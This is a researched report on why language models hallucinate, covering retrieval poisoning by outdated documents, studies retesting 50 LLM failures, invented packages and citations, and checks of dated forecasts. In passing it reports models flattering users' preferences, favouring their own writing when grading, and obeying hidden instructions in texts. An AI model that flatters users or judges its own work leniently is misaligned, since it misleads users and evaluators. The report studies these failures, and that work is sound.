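A model doesn't need much knowledge to abstain well. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply decline, while a model that knows some has to judge how confident to be in its answer. Results for two small open-weight models also support the view that abstention and knowledge are separate. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on people, companies, paintings and other things drawn at random from a public database. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which are similar in size and breadth of knowledge, each gave a recognisably correct description 38.8% of the time. Llama abstained on 31.2% of the questions and gave a false description on 30.0%. Gemma abstained on only 2.5%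 and gave a false description on 58.7%, almost twice Llama's rate.

A model can abstain too often. GPT-5 mini declined to answer about half of the questions in the same tests. Its developers could have lowered its rate of falsehoods further by making it decline more, but fewer people would have wanted to use it.

### How many facts fit into a model

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, and laboratory studies put the capacity of each weight at 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge. The year a museum opened takes about 9 bits to store if it could be any year in the last five centuries, so it needs at least two to five weights. Reasoning can't reduce that number, because the year can't be deduced from anything else the model has learned.

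*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this limit to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. Its test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, from facts that a tiny model can recall to the research topics of rarely cited computer scientists. Li started by informally asking each new model about Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges.

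Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Size explained 91% of the variation in scores. On that trend, a model with a hundredth of the weights scores about 32 points lower.

Newer models were hardly better at recalling facts than older models of the same size. Li fitted accuracy to size and release date for 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Accuracy at a given size rose 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so it may not have risen at all. But other researchers have estimated that the size needed for a given score on reasoning benchmarks halves every three and a half months. At that pace, factual accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

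Under Li's central estimate, a model of fixed size behaves each year as if it had 1.3 times as many parameters as the year before; at the top of the interval, the factor is 1.8. If hardware also improves 1.43-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, the cost of holding a fixed stock of facts would fall roughly 1.8- to 2.6-fold a year. The price of a given score on mathematics and science benchmarks has fallen faster, by 5- to 13-fold a year, so a forecast that applies that rate to unaided factual accuracy is likely to be too optimistic.

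This conclusion is weaker for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Among these models, the total number of parameters predicted factual recall better than the number used for each token. A developer can therefore add knowledge without adding the same amount of computation, though someone still has to pay for the chips that hold all the weights in memory.

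Longer reasoning increased recall only slightly. In 30 comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off, it raised the score by an average of 2.3 points, though it lowered the score in some. It helped most on moderately obscure questions and not at all on the hardest, as one would expect if reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but adds no new ones.

Li's size estimates are imprecise, with a 90% interval of about threefold in either direction. The scores can also understate a model's knowledge, because an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, compared with 71.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, and Li attributes such declines mostly to more frequent refusals. If newer open-weight models also abstain more, their stored knowledge may have grown somewhat faster over time than their scores.

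*KGHaluBench* shows that larger models improve more at recognising a subject than at getting its details right. Each question asks for a 200-word overview of a subject, including three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. A model can fail the recognition step by describing the wrong thing altogether, or it can get the particular facts wrong. Robertson and colleagues found that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed the recognition step in 54.8% of the answers they attempted, compared with 11.9% for large proprietary models, a reduction of nearly four-fifths. Errors of detail fell by only about half, from about 51.5% to 27%.

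The share of answers with two or three wrong facts also fell, from 52.9% to 19.1%, but 39.7% of the large models' answers still had exactly one. These figures overstate outright falsehoods, because the graders also marked a fact wrong if the model left it out. The automatic check on recognition also agreed with human judges only 79% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and bigger models should have cut the errors of detail further since then, but Li's results suggest that each further cut takes several times as many parameters.

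A small, cheap model therefore can't store as many facts as a large one, and the evidence doesn't point to a training method that would change this soon. It can still be reliable if it looks up the facts it lacks or declines to answer without them.

### Facts the model has but does not use

Models make some errors even when the relevant fact is stored in their weights. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. One example describes a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and offers Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as possible answers. A model may still choose Einstein, because the training text links him so strongly with relativity that the "not" has little effect.

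Across 2,925 such questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately, and in many cases the model got those right but still picked the wrong scientist.

Everyday questions can mislead models in the same way. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommended walking, presumably because most texts about short distances do, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions of this type, Gemini made 18 mistakes, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182. The questions were designed to mislead, so these error rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see.

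Storing more facts in the model or giving it a search engine doesn't address this cause, because the model already has the information it needs. But the tenfold spread between models on the same questions is hard to explain by a fixed limit, and it suggests that better training can remove much of the problem.

### What search repairs and what it leaves

Retrieval gives the model documents or search results to answer from. It is the obvious remedy for rare facts and for small models, and it has cut error rates sharply on some tests. It can't supply facts that nobody has published, such as a private person's birthday. It also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI's paper notes that under right-or-wrong grading, a model whose search finds no answer still scores best by guessing.

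A retrieved document can also be out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. For example, in 2024 the US Supreme Court overturned a forty-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies. The researchers first found the questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then gave it one genuine but outdated document and asked again.

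The old document turned 30% of the correct answers from Llama models and 37% of those from Qwen models into wrong ones, even though the prompt didn't tell the models to trust it. When the prompt told them to follow it, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a smaller stress test, 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers became wrong in this way. Larger models were no more resistant than small ones. The open models followed matching documents with current information in 97% to 100% of cases, so they could read the documents but had trouble judging whether one still applied.

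Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with two different dates for the question, one before the advice changed and one after, and the answers were nearly the same. But when the prompt included the date the old advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on whether the information came as a sentence or a table. Smaller models improved less.

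This problem comes mostly from the documents the model searches rather than from the model itself, so better tools could remove much of it. A hospital or law firm that marks withdrawn guidance in its own files can pass that information to the model with each document. On the open web, often nobody does this marking. A method that ranked search results partly by date cut the damage by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and it needed accurate dates.

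Misreading of sources is harder to fix. Even with search, about half of GPT-5.2's claims on HalluHard's research questions lacked support in the pages it cited, and unreadable PDFs explain only some of that. The rest comes from the model misreading its sources. Having a second model compare each claim with its source is a plausible remedy, but its cost rises with the length of the answer.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

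Several mathematical results that seem to imply language models will always state falsehoods depend on assumptions that a real product need not satisfy.

The oldest result in the same line of work as the birthday theorem is Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It assumes that the model fits the statistics of its training text and that no pattern separates true unseen statements from false ones. *Innovation* (2026) formally states the second assumption as the condition that every unseen statement has the same chance of being true. Birthdays come close to meeting this condition, but most knowledge doesn't, because a model that has never read a particular sentence about Paris can still tell that "Paris is in Brazil" is unlikely. A looser version of the condition lets the chances differ by a fixed factor. The bound also becomes uninformative when the training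 text is very large compared with the number of unseen statements.

Both the 2023 theorem and its successor concern the model immediately after pre-training. A developer who changes the model later violates the first assumption, usually intentionally.

A separate line of theory, generation in the limit, treats learning as a game without probabilities. An opponent secretly picks a language, meaning any infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection. The opponent reveals one valid string after another and must eventually reveal them all. After each one, the algorithm has to produce a valid string it hasn't seen. It wins if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

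Suppose the strings are whole numbers and each language consists of the multiples of some number. The opponent reveals 12, then 30, then 18. The algorithm can't tell whether the language is the multiples of 1, 2, 3 or 6, but it doesn't need to, because any new multiple of 6, such as 24, is valid in all four. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved a general version of this. For any countable collection of languages, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list, some algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes, so falsehoods are avoidable in this setting.

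However, an algorithm that plays safe by offering only multiples of 6 misses most of the language if the opponent chose the multiples of 2. Later work showed that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or leave out some valid ones.

The most recent results in this line of work look more pessimistic. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied how often an algorithm must make mistakes if it is allowed to keep making them forever. They showed that for any error rate above zero, up to 100%, there is a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate with that error rate but no lower. For at least one collection, the opponent can stop any algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

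These collections are all uncountable, so no numbered list could contain all their members. If every language in a collection has a finite written description, such as a grammar or a computer program, the collection is countable and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive result covers it. The harsh results therefore have little bearing on chatbots. The game also differs from a conversation, because the algorithm never receives a question and must produce a string at every step, with no way to reply "I don't know".

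OpenAI's paper, co-written by both researchers who proved the 2023 theorem, bases its answer mainly on that missing option. It describes a program with a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator. The program answers "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, so hallucination isn't inevitable for every system. Under the paper's own theorem, a model that makes no errors must have a large δ, so it can't faithfully imitate its training text, but the theorem doesn't rule out building one. The same reply covers problems that are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key, because abstaining is a valid answer there too.

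The reply refutes the claim that falsehoods are mathematically unavoidable. It is less reassuring about general-purpose models, because the database program is safe only by being nearly useless. A chatbot that has to answer questions nobody wrote down in advance must judge its own reliability, and answering only above a confidence threshold limits errors without eliminating them. Even a perfectly calibrated model that answers whenever it is more than 99% sure can be wrong on up to 1 in 100 of its answers. Real models do worse. With the consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 70 of every 100 SimpleQA questions and got 9 of those 70 wrong, or 13%, even though the check also made it withhold ten correct answers.

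## Which known failures have faded as models were replaced

Training can remove only some causes of falsehood, so some well-known failures should disappear as developers replace their models, while others persist. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) used 20 newer models to repeat the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They found that 22 of the 50 effects had largely disappeared, including invented references. But over much the same years, the number of invented references in published research papers rose steeply.

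### Fifty findings, tested again

The findings date from late 2022 to late 2025. The 20 models came out between July 2024 and September 2026. They come from eight developers and include small, large, open-weight and proprietary models. Queen and Zou kept the original setup for each finding.

They put every effect on one scale, the relative effect size, so that they could compare results as different as a miscounted letter and a social bias. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has disappeared. If the model in a paper invented 55% of its references and a newer one invents 11%, the relative effect size is 11 / 55 = 0.2. For each finding, they fitted a trend line by model release date and took its value on 30 September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if that value was 0.2 or less.

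| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in unusual number bases, missing facts in the middle of a long text, inventing references, dropping a correct answer when the user objects |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing software packages, hallucinating in niche subjects, losing track of instructions over several turns, falling for hidden instructions in a text |
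| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring the model's own writing when judging, praising whatever the user prefers, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

A model can avoid most of the expired failures by working carefully through the text in front of it. Five of the nine findings about reasoning are in the expired group. Failures that depend on what a model has stored are more common in the weakened group. One is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned who someone's mother is can't name the mother's child. Hallucination in niche subjects has also weakened but not expired, which fits Li's result that a model's stock of obscure facts grows mainly with its size.

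Failures in matters of taste have been more persistent. Models have become less likely to abandon a right answer under pressure but more likely to praise what a user already likes, plausibly because wrong answers lower a developer's benchmark scores, while the people who rate answers tend to enjoy praise. Models also increasingly prefer their own writing, which matters when testers use one model to grade another, though less on factual tests that have an answer key.

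The findings that no longer hold remained true for about 16 months on average after publication, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in Nature. Models stopped overcomplicating simple arithmetic within six weeks of the paper that described the problem. Their tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

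Academic publishing can take nearly sixteen months. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) cites an April 2026 article in PLOS One, which reported that doctoral students outperform generative AI on essay and fill-in-the-blank questions. The study tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and acknowledged the limitation. *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (Axios, 2026) mentions a study of AI therapy that used GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. Readers who see such results in the news can easily assume they describe current models.

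### Invented references since 2023

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews and checked whether the cited works were real. They found that 55% did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invent references, though some still do. Turner reads their chart as showing that the best current models invent references at a rate at or close to zero.

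This decline is larger than the verdict "expired" requires. The trend line would also have counted as expired if it had ended at 11%, a fifth of 55%, but no court or journal would accept one invented reference in nine.

Another test shows how much the prompt matters. A team from Nankai and Tsinghua universities had 13 models generate 375,440 citations across 40 fields of computer science, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트가 학술 논문 망친다…'유령 인용' 81% 늘어*, published in February 2026. The share of invented works ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 51%. Those models are older than the best ones in Queen and Zou's panel, which probably explains much of the difference. But the rate also rose with the claimed publication year, and almost 99% of the works the models dated to 2025 did not exist. A model can't recall a paper that came out after its training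 data ended, so a request for the newest research is a harder test than a 2023 prompt about an established topic. A model with web search is a better choice for finding recent papers.

The disappearance of invented references solves only half of the citation problem, because a real reference can still fail to support the sentence that cites it, as the HalluHard results showed.

### How far to trust the 44%

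Queen and Zou chose findings from widely cited papers, which developers read. Companies are likely to fix a failure that embarrasses them in the press sooner than one that few people have noticed, so 44% is probably too high for failures in general. Well-known effects are also often the largest, and large effects tend to shrink when anyone repeats the experiment, even on the same model.

Some less famous failures have barely faded. Mesut Cicek and colleagues at Washington State University gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from business research and asked whether the research supported each one, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*. ChatGPT recognised 13.6% of the unsupported hypotheses in 2024, when it ran on GPT-3.5, and 16.4% in 2025, when it ran on GPT-5 mini. On Queen and Zou's scale, its rate of failing to spot them fell from 1 to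 0.97 (83.6 / 86.4). In another 2025 study, newer chatbots overstated research findings more often than older ones did, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and the first study compared only cheap models, so these results are reason to doubt that every failure fades but are not evidence about the best models of late 2026.

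The list also leaves out failures that occur only with newer models or uses, because all 50 findings on it date from late 2025 or earlier.

The models may also have trained on the published prompts. The number of Rs in "strawberry" has appeared in so many articles that a model could answer correctly without being able to count letters. Fresh words can test for this, and a model that has learned to spell a word out before counting will pass. Training on the general type of task repairs the failure in a way that memorising one answer doesn't. Invented references are less affected, because the 2023 paper doesn't contain a correct literature review for a model to copy.

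Old tests can also err in the opposite direction, making a failure look more persistent than it is. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular factuality tests in *When Benchmarks Age* and warned that their fixed contents have become outdated. A model that gives the current correct answer loses points if the answer key still has an old one.

The fitted lines add some uncertainty because they rest on only twenty models, and scores can jump from one release to the next. *The Moving Target*, an audit of three successive versions of four open-source model families, found changes between neighbouring versions well above what chance would produce. A straight trend line can also run past zero. The original finding that models prefer AI-written abstracts to human ones counts as expired because its trend has reversed, so a different preference may have replaced it.

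The 16-month average is a reasonable guess for how long a fixable failure lasts, but a poor one for a failure picked at random. It covers only the 22 findings that had expired and leaves out the 28 that hadn't, so it understates how long failures last overall. A finding from late 2025 could enter the average only by expiring in under a year. The oldest model in the panel dates from July 2024, so the panel also can't directly show when a 2023 failure faded if it did so before then.

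A single trend line mixes small models with large ones. Queen and Zou point out that a finding can expire even if the effect remains strong in some individual models. This may not matter much for a letter-counting puzzle, since a small model can learn to spell, but it matters a lot for failures that come from missing facts. A company that runs a small open-weight model on its own computers should test that model before assuming such a failure has faded.

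### Invented software packages

Programmers build software from packages, which are ready-made bundles of code that they install by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Language models sometimes tell them to install a package that doesn't exist. This can be dangerous because anyone can register the missing name and publish malicious code under it.

Queen and Zou classify this failure as weakened. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), published in May and corrected in November, is less encouraging. It independently retests a 2024 study led by Joseph Spracklen, which collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Churilov gave the same 39,969 programming questions to five models available in April 2026. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, compared with 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the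 2024 study.

So the best model in the 2026 test did no better than the best one two years earlier. How much the failure has weakened depends on which 2024 figure serves as the starting point:

| 2024 starting point | 2026 figure | Share of the effect that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source average, 21.7% | DeepSeek V3.2, 4.80% | 0.22 |
| Commercial average, 5.2% | Average of the five models, 4.46% | 0.86 |
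| Best model, 3.59% | Best model, 3.63% | 1.01 |

The same retest therefore supports calling the failure "nearly expired" for open models and "unchanged" for the best models. The first row overstates the improvement, because it compares one of the strongest open models of 2026 with an average that included many weaker ones. Churilov cautions that smaller and older models still in use may have rates like those of 2024.

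The correction in November makes the comparison with 2024 harder. Churilov's first versions put the range at 4.62% to 6.10%. They relied on old lists of package names and counted some correct code as wrong, because the name in a program can differ from the name in the registry. Python programmers install PyYAML, for instance, but write "import yaml". Checking every name against the live registries lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. Nobody has redone the 2024 figures in the same way. If they contain similar mistakes, the old models had lower error rates than reported and there has been even less progress.

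Churilov's choice of models has the opposite effect. He calls all five frontier models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini are small and cheap, and Google had already replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stronger model. He ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning and both Claude models without extended thinking. The retest is good evidence about the inexpensive models that many programmers use, but weak evidence about the strongest models of its time, let alone those of December 2026.

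Refusals change the ranking. Churilov counts a response as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code. A refusal mentions no packages, so it lowers a rate per response but doesn't affect a rate per package mentioned. The last column below excludes refusals from the count of responses.

| Model | Refusals | Invented, per package mentioned | Responses with an invented package | The same, without refusals |
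|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest error rate per package mentioned but the lowest per response, mostly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. Excluding those refusals, it falls to third. Haiku has the lowest error rate on two of the three measures and refused the fewest questions, so its result doesn't come from declining hard ones. It's unclear whether GPT-5.4-mini's does, because the questions it refused may have been the ones where it would have made the most mistakes.

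Spracklen's team released the questions in January 2025, so the 2026 models may have been trained on them, which would make their results look better than they should. Churilov did not write new questions to check for this.

Invented package names should be easy to catch outside the model, because a program can quickly look each one up in the registry. Churilov excluded coding agents that search or run their own code, which would usually notice that an installation had failed. But the lookup stops working once an attacker has registered the name. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had become real packages within about six months, at least one of them containing malware. All five models invented the same 104 names, which made up 42% of all invented mentions, so an attacker who registers one of these names can reach the customers of several AI companies.

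### How total errors can rise while error rates fall

A model's error rate describes one answer. The number of errors that reach the public also depends on how many answers people ask for and how many they check:

errors in print = references drafted by models × share invented × share nobody catches

Here is an invented example.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| References drafted by models | 200,000 | 20,000,000 |
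| Share invented | 50% | 2% |
| Share of those nobody catches | 10% | 25% |
| Invented references in print | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The models became 25 times more reliable, and the number of invented references in print still rose tenfold.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the failure in the last row, invented references, in scientific papers. They searched databases such as Google Scholar for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references have no match because of a formatting slip or an obscure source, and the share of unmatched titles was fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers treated the excess since then as invented. By August 2025 it had reached 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint collection for the social sciences and law. Assuming the trend continued to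 December, they estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 across four collections.

A second team, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, audited 2.47 million biomedical papers for The Lancet. The team found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

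The two teams agree on the direction but differ widely on the amount in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers. The Lancet audit by Topaz's team identified 4,046 fabricated references there in just over three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 for August 2025 alone. Papers in the Lancet audit have about 39 references each, so even its latest rate is about 0.014% of references, against 0.27% in the other study. Zhao and colleagues estimated the excess of unmatched titles after 2022, which would include titles that became harder to match for other reasons. Topaz's team counted individual references, which may miss cases. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the monthly total behind Zhao and colleagues' annual estimate of 146,932. Using the Lancet rate for that part would bring the annual estimate closer to 60,000. Zhao and colleagues call their number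 a lower bound, but the Lancet audit makes that hard to accept for the biomedical part.

Nature describes an analysis of nearly 18,000 computer-science conference papers in which the share with at least one possibly invented reference also rose, from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

Wider use of language models is the most obvious explanation. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in fields, and in individual papers, whose wording suggests heavy use of the models. They also found that many papers have a few invented references and very few have mostly invented ones, which fits authors accepting lists of suggestions without checking each one. Topaz's team doesn't rule out other causes, including paper mills, which produce fake research for sale, and changes in how databases index papers.

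Topaz also points to the continued use of older models. That effect looks modest among software developers, since most traffic on the platform Vercel goes to models less than two months old, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, though 20% of teams there still used Claude Haiku 4.5 about a year after its release. Academics who use whichever chatbot is free may well switch more slowly, but neither audit recorded which model an author had used.

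Publication delays mean that the model used for a paper is even older. Biomedical papers take roughly 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so most of those in the last weeks of the Lancet audit were submitted in the second half of 2025 or earlier. Zhao's data stop in August 2025. Nearly all the invented references in both studies therefore come from models older than those Queen and Zou found almost never invent references, and neither study can show yet whether the newest models have slowed the rise.

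Researchers check AI output less than they say they do. ZDNet Korea's article also covers the Nankai and Tsinghua team's survey of 94 researchers. Of those who used AI, 87% said they always verify its output, yet 41.5% copied formatted references without checking them. Among 30 reviewers, 77% did not check reference lists thoroughly. Later checks also miss most non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, and that 85.3% of those in biology preprints remain in the journal version. Outside science, there may be no reviewer. TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI* relays an investigation by GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, that found only five of the KPMG report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources.

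Published errors also remain after the models that made them are replaced. When Topaz's team finished its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of invented works that appear in Google Scholar because some paper has cited them, so later authors who check there will find an entry.

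## Dated predictions and how they turned out

Executives, researchers and critics have made public predictions about the cost and accuracy of language models since 2023, and enough of the deadlines have passed to check them. The best-known people who set a date for the end of hallucination were all wrong. The forecast that a given level of performance would get about ten times cheaper each year has held up much better. Sceptics have a good record on accuracy, but few of them made predictions specific enough to be proved wrong.

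### Three deadlines for the end of hallucination

At a talk in New Delhi in June 2023, the computer scientist Ganesh Bagler asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about hallucinations. Altman replied, "I think we will get the hallucination problem to a much, much better place." He guessed that this would take "a year and a half, two years" and added that "at that point we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will …*).

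That answer contains two forecasts, both due between December 2024 and June 2025. The forecast that people would stop talking about hallucinations is easy to check, and it failed. Axios published *Why AI is still making things up* on 4 June 2025, almost exactly two years after the Delhi event. In September 2025 OpenAI itself called hallucinations "stubbornly hard to fully solve".

Altman's forecast of a "much, much better place" has no test or threshold, so whether it came true depends on the measure used. OpenAI's successor to o4-mini, released in August 2025, gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini did. If that counts as "much, much better", the forecast came true about two months late.

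In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and was then running the start-up Inflection AI, told The Economic Club of New York (2023) not to assume that hallucinations would be around for another decade. He expected to "largely eliminate hallucinations entirely", "probably in the next two years", or by October 2025.

Hallucinations were not "largely eliminated" by Suleyman's deadline. A month later, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots about the letters PGGB, and all three made up an answer. Suleyman's best defence is that he didn't say which task he meant. By October 2025 some models had hallucination rates below 1% when summarising documents, which "largely eliminated" fairly describes. But he was answering a question about misinformation and other harms of AI, which suggests he meant something much broader than summaries.

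Suleyman, whose company built chatbots, was at the club to talk about his new book. His later forecast for 2025, in *Agents of action*, was far more modest. He wrote that AI would be "way smarter and more accurate" that year, a prediction that would be hard to get wrong.

Raza Habib, who ran Humanloop, a London start-up that worked on making language model training more efficient, gave the shortest deadline. On a conference panel in April 2024 he said he was optimistic that hallucinations could be solved, and when pressed for a date he answered "Within a year" (Royle, 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*). Unlike the other two, he gave a technical reason. He said models are well calibrated until preference training undoes this calibration. "So the knowledge is kind of there already," Habib said, and developers only had to work out how to preserve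 it.

The premise was sound, since OpenAI's measurements on GPT-4 show the same thing, but it was no basis for predicting how long the fix would take. In April 2025, the month Habib's year ran out, OpenAI released o4-mini, which hardly ever abstained. In autumn 2026, the guess rates of leading models still differed enormously, so only some developers have completed much of the fix.

The headline called the problem "solvable", and a problem can be solvable for years before anyone solves it, so continued hallucinations don't disprove the prediction. Habib also said that models didn't need to be free of hallucinations to be useful, since people are used to products that sometimes get things wrong. That part of his answer has held up best, because Anthropic's revenue has risen sharply since then even though its models have continued to make things up.

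### What a forecasting crowd expected

All three men had something to sell, unlike the volunteers on Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events and are scored once the answer is known. The Metaculus question *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) used the original GPT-4 as its baseline and 30 June 2025 as its deadline. It opened in the same month as Altman's Delhi answer and is close to a numerical version of it.

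The question resolved No. In December 2024, with about half a year left, the 47 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of Yes at 80%. When the question closed, there were 65 forecasters and the estimate was 10%.

Metaculus also publishes a baseline score, which is 0 for someone who always answers 50%. For a yes-or-no question the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the outcome that happened, averaged over the life of the question. The crowd scored −85.7, so

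p = 2^(−1.857) ≈ 0.28

and its record was about as bad as that of a person who held Yes at 72% for two years. The combined forecast still beat the average participant. Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation for the executives' optimism, then, because a crowd with little to gain made much the same mistake.

### Huang's two answers

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in Hong Kong in November 2024 that people still had to decide for themselves whether an answer was hallucinated. Answers that people could "largely trust" were "several years away", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*. About fifteen months later he told CNBC that AI had become "super useful, no longer hallucinating", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating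 himself*.

The later remark was about the present, so it can be judged without a deadline, and it was false. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* compared it with the HalluHard results from early 2026, in which the best set-up still failed about 30% of the time, even with web search.

The Decoder also suggests, charitably, that Huang may have meant errors had become too rare for most people to notice. That claim would be easier to defend, but it is about what people notice, and the errors that remain after web search are mostly ones that take careful reading to find. The rebuttal also goes too far when it cites OpenAI as admitting that hallucinations will likely never go away, since OpenAI maintains that they are not inevitable.

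Both times, Huang argued for more computing, which uses the chips Nvidia sells. In 2024 he gave unreliable answers as a reason to "keep increasing our computation". In 2026 he said that because AI was useful, companies with twice as much computing would earn four times the revenue.

### The sceptics' record

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the pessimists' best-known statement in 2023. "This isn't fixable," she told O'Brien. "It's inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases." The statement includes no date and no threshold for "fixable", so it can't be proved wrong on any particular day, and Bender's supporters can cite each new error as confirmation.

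In the same interview, Bender said that even if developers could tune models to be right more often, she expected the remaining errors to be harder for readers to notice "because they are more obscure". This fits the results on HalluHard, where web search removed most of the invented sources but left many claims that the real sources didn't support.

Bender also said that when a model's text turns out to be correct, "that is by chance". As a claim about reliability, this has held up poorly. Gemini 3 Pro answers most SimpleQA questions correctly from memory, and random guesses would almost never be right. Bender may have meant only that a model has no concept of truth, which test scores don't settle.

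Some of the caution came from inside the industry. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told O'Brien in the same month that models would predict the next word inaccurately at "some rate". Her prediction went against her company's commercial interest and turned out to be correct.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, wrote with "high confidence" that hallucinations would "continue to haunt generative AI" that year. They did. A one-year forecast that a known problem will persist is usually safe, but this one deserves some credit. Suleyman and Habib had both promised the opposite for 2025, and the Metaculus crowd was at 80% for a fivefold improvement within weeks of Marcus's post. (A fivefold improvement could have come true and left plenty of hallucinations, so the crowd and Marcus weren't strictly in conflict.)

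In that post, Marcus wrote that AI "will presumably solve all of these someday", referring to a list that included factuality, but that current techniques were not adequate. Although he is often thought to consider the problem permanent, his disagreement with Altman was mainly about method and timing.

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence forecasts for 2025 as correct, but he did the scoring himself. A critic gave 3.25 points to Marcus's seven forecasts for 2024, which he had called "pretty much right on the money". The critic compared each forecast with its opposite and asked which better described the year. Marcus called this reading uncharitable. Both agreed that nobody had found a robust solution to hallucinations, and they disagreed mostly over words such as "modest" and "massive".

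Marcus also hedges his predictions. He predicted that 2025 would be known as the year of the peak bubble, but added that valuations "may go up before they fall", so a rise in 2026 would not refute him. He has as much at stake in the failure of language models as Altman has in their success, with a public reputation and a newsletter that had 50,000 subscribers at the start of 2025. To his credit, he also admitted being "flat out wrong about investors".

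Here are the accuracy forecasts, set against the four parts of a checkable forecast:

| Forecast | Quantity | Test | Threshold | Deadline | Result |
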